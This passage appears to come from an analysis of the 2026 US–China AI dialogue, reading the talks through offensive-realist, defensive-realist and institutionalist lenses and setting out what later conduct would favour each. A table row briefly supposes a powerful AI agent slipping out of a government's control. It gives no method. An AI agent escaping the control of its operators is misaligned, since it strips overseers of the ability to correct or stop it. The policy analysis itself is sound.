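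The main surprise is how little the two governments announced about non-experts, although Bessent's original aim was to keep powerful models from non-state actors. China's September text does not mention this aim, and the practices Bessent listed in November would address it only indirectly. This may be because relative gains matter again when governments try to act on this shared interest. A serious effort to keep dangerous models from terrorists would have to restrict open-weight releases. Chinese developers rely heavily on these releases to win users abroad, and Bessent has blamed Chinese models for AI-based attacks. Restrictions could therefore hurt China more than the United States, even if both countries needed them.

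Some Chinese scholars made a similar forecast. *China US launch AI dialogue*, by aisafetychina, quotes one expert who called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommended narrow topics, including technical exchanges on safety evaluation and a way to communicate about incidents. The governments chose both of these topics. Such forecasts are fairly easy to get right, because rivals nearly always find it easier to talk about accidents than to limit their own strength.

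### Three readings of the talks

An offensive realist would say that the talks restrained neither state. The United States kept its chip controls, China kept building its own chip industry, and each could continue its most advanced AI projects. Pogled.info's *Вашингтон и Пекин вече спорят за разпределението на силата* (2026), a Bulgarian summary of Mearsheimer's comments on the September summit, attributes to him much the same view, that both states kept their freedom to develop AI and were willing to give up almost none of their strategic position.

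Defensive realists could reply that the agreements are a first step toward reassurance. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) again recommends cooperating on safety while competing. An incident channel may also make each side less likely to panic. But by Kydd's standard the agreements are weak signals. They would not hinder a state that wanted to dominate the other, so such a state would sign them too.

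For institutionalists, the important change is that officials will meet again. Regular talks could settle what counts as an incident, give each side a record of the other's conduct and make later agreements easier to check. But the history of earlier channels is discouraging. More than two years passed between the Geneva talks and the next official exchange on AI. Beijing also suspended a military hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but used it little, UA.News reports.

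All three readings fit what the governments had done by November. They differ more clearly about what should come next.

| Later conduct | Offensive reading | Defensive reading | Institutionalist reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state loses control of a powerful AI agent | It warns late, or not at all, if a warning would reveal a weakness or a useful capability. | It warns early and sends evidence, because a frightened rival is dangerous. | It warns if earlier reports brought reports in return. |
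| A crisis begins over Taiwan | Either side may cut the channel to put pressure on the other. | Both try to keep it open, because misreading is most dangerous then. | It is more likely to stay open if officials already use it routinely. |
| Inspectors become able to check limits on training | The leader still refuses equal limits if it expects to win. | Both become more willing to accept limits. | The dialogue helps them agree on limits, with regular reviews. |

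If either government gave up something it valued, that would be more informative than another meeting. Washington might ease a chip control in return for inspections, or Beijing might let foreign experts observe tests of its strongest models. The offensive reading would gain support if both governments kept refusing such exchanges after they had good ways to verify them, and lose support if they accepted equal limits while one of them expected to win.

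The agreements also depend partly on trade. Bessent handles both subjects, and the trade truce, which the two governments had extended by two months, was due to expire around 10 January 2027. If the AI talks stopped whenever the trade talks did, that would suggest that the governments valued the AI talks mainly as a bargaining chip. The defensive and institutionalist readings would both be more convincing if the incident channel kept working through a tariff dispute.
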